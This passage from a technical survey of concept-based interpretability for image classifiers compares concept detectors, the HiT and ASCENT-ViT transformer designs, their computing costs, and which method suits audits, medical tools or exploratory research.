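| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
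| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy did not reveal the failures. The correct rule barely beat guessing (2.8%) with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects described in text.

Grounding DINO's concept predictions were 85% accurate but led to only 4% class accuracy, because it often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so "absent" is usually the right answer, but a classifier can't identify a red striped square if "red", "striped" and "square" are marked absent. The researchers attribute the failure to the artificial pictures, which look very different from the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on. It may do much better on real images.

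The second row is more encouraging. Random labelling errors mostly cancel out during training, but consistent ones don't, such as a labeller that reports a boat whenever it sees water. For common training losses, the detectors come out right if

average of (label error × z) = 0

that is, if the errors are unrelated to the encoder's features.

The study proposes two checks based on these results. One applies when the concept images come from a different collection than the task's images. We can train a small classifier to tell the two sets' activations apart, and the more easily it does so, the less we should trust the concept detectors. Across pairs of the artificial datasets, how easily the classifier separated them had a correlation above 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors. This check needs no concept labels for the task.

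The other check, which measures the correlation between labelling errors and features, is less convincing. Grounding DINO scored best (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The differences are tiny, and the order is the reverse of that under the correct rule.

Most of these experiments used convolutional encoders. The algebra applies equally to a vision transformer, but the size of the labelling problem could differ.

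### A transformer that keeps patches apart

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, changed the architecture so that patches can't exchange information through attention. In each layer of their model, HiT, the patch tokens z_j and the class token t change as follows, leaving out normalisation:

z_j ← z_j + MLP(z_j)

t ← t + attention from t to the patches

The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes only patch tokens here. The class token receives only sums of patch contributions, so we can split each class score exactly into one contribution per patch per layer.

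An averaging head also allows an exact split into patch contributions, but its patch tokens may contain information about distant objects. In HiT's basic design, a patch token can contain information only about its own pixels and position. Other patches still affect how much it contributes, because the attention weights depend on the class token, which already contains information from those patches. Hiding one patch can therefore change the contributions of the rest.

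The loss in accuracy is large. On ImageNet, the base-size HiT reached 75.0%, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, and 83.6% for the newer DeiT3-B. On five smaller datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets, HiT was 5.1 to 6.8 points behind DeiT-B.

Longer training might close some of the gap. Training the small HiT for 600 passes through the data instead of 300 raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 71.4%, and Jeanneret and colleagues believe it was still improving.

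But much of the loss seems to come from the separation itself. The 75.0% version already averages neighbouring tokens in two-by-two blocks, so its deeper tokens cover more than one patch. Without this averaging, accuracy was 71.5%. In another version, replacing the averaging with a convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens more freely, which undoes part of the separation.

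HiT's maps identified the evidence better than two standard methods applied to the same model. The researchers started from a blank image and restored an ImageNet picture's regions in order of importance. The average class probability, where higher is better, was 0.57 with HiT's own maps, 0.49 with Grad-CAM and 0.40 with attention rollout.

These are still heat maps, so we would have to cluster HiT's tokens to get concepts. No cluster should be active on grass just because there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image. But a patch of 16 by 16 pixels is often too small to tell a beak from a twig, so the concepts might be mostly colours, textures and small shapes.

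### A transformer trained on annotated concepts

ASCENT-ViT, by Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, instead trains a vision transformer to match concepts that people have marked. It adds three parts to the transformer:

1. A small convolutional network extracts features at three scales, so that the model can represent both small and large details.
2. An attention step adds these features to the patch tokens.
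3. A second attention step compares every patch with every concept, such as a wing colour or beak shape, and predicts the class from the resulting weights.

If A is the table of attention weights for concepts with a location and H the table of human annotations, the training loss is

classification loss + λ‖A − H‖

The second term penalises the model for placing a concept where people did not mark it. The constant λ sets how much this counts.

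ASCENT-ViT reports a gain in accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary ViT-Base reached 82.91%, the same model with only the concept attention added reached 84.41%, and the full design reached 85.73%. These figures come from single runs, though the full design averaged 85.71% over three. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra convolutional features and the additional human labels, so the result doesn't show that interpretability by itself improves accuracy.

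On ViT-Large, the full design marked 87.2% of the annotated concept pixels in the bird photographs, compared with 83.6% for the concept attention alone. This score doesn't penalise marking too much, so a map that covered the whole picture would get 100%.

The main drawback is the need to annotate images. The bird dataset has body parts marked in 11,788 photographs, but few other datasets have such annotations. For a dataset of animals, Sinha and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark ten selected concepts, which saves labour but can introduce consistent errors of the kind that damage concept bottlenecks.

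ASCENT-ViT also doesn't stop patches from mixing information in the underlying transformer. Its concept weights are continuous numbers, so they could carry information beyond the named concepts, as bottleneck scores can. Testing the model with a fixed, correct rule for combining concepts would show how much its predictions depend on the named concepts.

### Computing costs

For dictionaries fitted class by class, Akash and colleagues give times for a ResNet34 on an RTX A4500 graphics card. The totals for 1,000 classes follow by multiplication:

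| Method | One class | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| LAD, fit only | 0.03 seconds | 30 seconds |
| CRAFT | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| FACE | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| LAD, preparation | about 21 seconds | 5.8 hours |

The language model that proposes the concepts takes about 15 of LAD's 21 seconds. The image-text maps presumably take most of the remaining six, which would make them about 200 times as slow as the fit.

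A vision transformer would take longer than the ResNet34. ViT-B/16 outputs 196 tokens of 768 numbers per image, six times as much data as the ResNet34's 49 vectors of 512. If LAD's fitting time grows in proportion, fitting 1,000 classes would take three minutes. Maps on the finer grid would need 196 runs of CLIP per photograph instead of 49, which would take roughly 24 seconds per class and nearly seven hours for all 1,000 classes.

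Fitting PACE's shared dictionary took less than a day per dataset on one A5000 graphics card, but the datasets had at most about 200 classes, so ImageNet could take much longer.

Retraining takes far more computation. HiT's training took 600 passes through ImageNet, and each training pass takes about three times as much computation as running the model, because it also computes gradients. Training therefore takes very roughly 1,800 times as much computation as running a similar frozen model over the same images once to collect its tokens. ASCENT-ViT needs less computation, with at most 50 passes through much smaller datasets and under 3% more parameters, but these figures don't include the annotators' time.

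If the classifier's owner adds a class by changing only the head, the patch tokens stay the same. With a separate dictionary for each class, we fit one for the new class and leave the others alone. With a shared dictionary, we first check how well it rebuilds tokens from the new class. If the error is high, we have to refit the dictionary and match, name and test its entries again.

Adding a class to KMEx requires only a few new prototypes, but some images from the old classes may then be closest to one of the new prototypes. A concept bottleneck needs a new head and possibly new concepts. HiT needs at least a new final layer, and ASCENT-ViT may also need annotations for the new class.

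If the owner instead retrains the whole classifier to add the class, the classifier's tokens change too, and every dictionary, prototype and concept detector built on the old tokens has to be refitted.

### Choosing for an audit, a medical tool or exploratory research

An audit should use the frozen model, because its purpose is to find out what the deployed system does. A shared dictionary is the best starting point for comparing classes, and a dictionary for one class is enough to investigate a single suspicious prediction. Either way, the auditor still has to delete the concepts inside the classifier and measure the effect.

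A concept bottleneck is a poor choice for auditing a deployed model. Suppose the model relies on a watermark, and the bottleneck has no concept for watermarks. The bottleneck's new head could recover the watermark from a combination of other concept scores. The explanation would then list "blue sky" and "smooth texture", and the audit would miss the model's reliance on the watermark.

The case for retraining is strongest for a medical tool that is still under development. Its developers can deploy the interpretable model itself, so the model they explain is also the one they use. They can also choose concepts that clinicians already look for.

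In *ViConEx-Med*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) built such a model with a separate token for each clinical concept. Its training labels record only whether a concept is present, but it also maps where the concept appears. For colours in skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection, its basic version was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Its maps scored 72% for overlap with hand-drawn outlines, but only about 38% for signs of disease in retinal photographs. The model doesn't output a diagnosis, and Patrício and colleagues offer it for triage, where a clinician reviews every patient.

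Developers should also test whether the concepts survive small changes to the image. Hu and colleagues made slight changes to skin images, designed to mislead the model. The label-free bottleneck's concept scores changed by 33% of their original size. A version of VCT that removes noise from its input reduced the change to 14%. On lung scans the improvement was much smaller, from 60% to 56%.

If a medical classifier is already in use, explaining the frozen model is more practical than replacing it, because a new model would have to be validated. The quality of the concepts then has to be checked for each kind of image. On retinal photographs, removing LAD's named concepts from a convolutional classifier had a larger effect than removing FACE's unnamed ones (0.954 against 0.863). On skin lesions, LAD's concepts mostly missed the interior of the lesion.

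Exploratory research can start by clustering one image set, which requires no labels and so little computation that a researcher can try several layers and numbers of clusters in an afternoon. Researchers can use the clusters to decide what to investigate, and a shared dictionary is worth fitting once a pattern seems to recur across classes. Retraining makes sense when the research question is about the architecture itself, such as how much accuracy a transformer loses when its patches can't exchange information.
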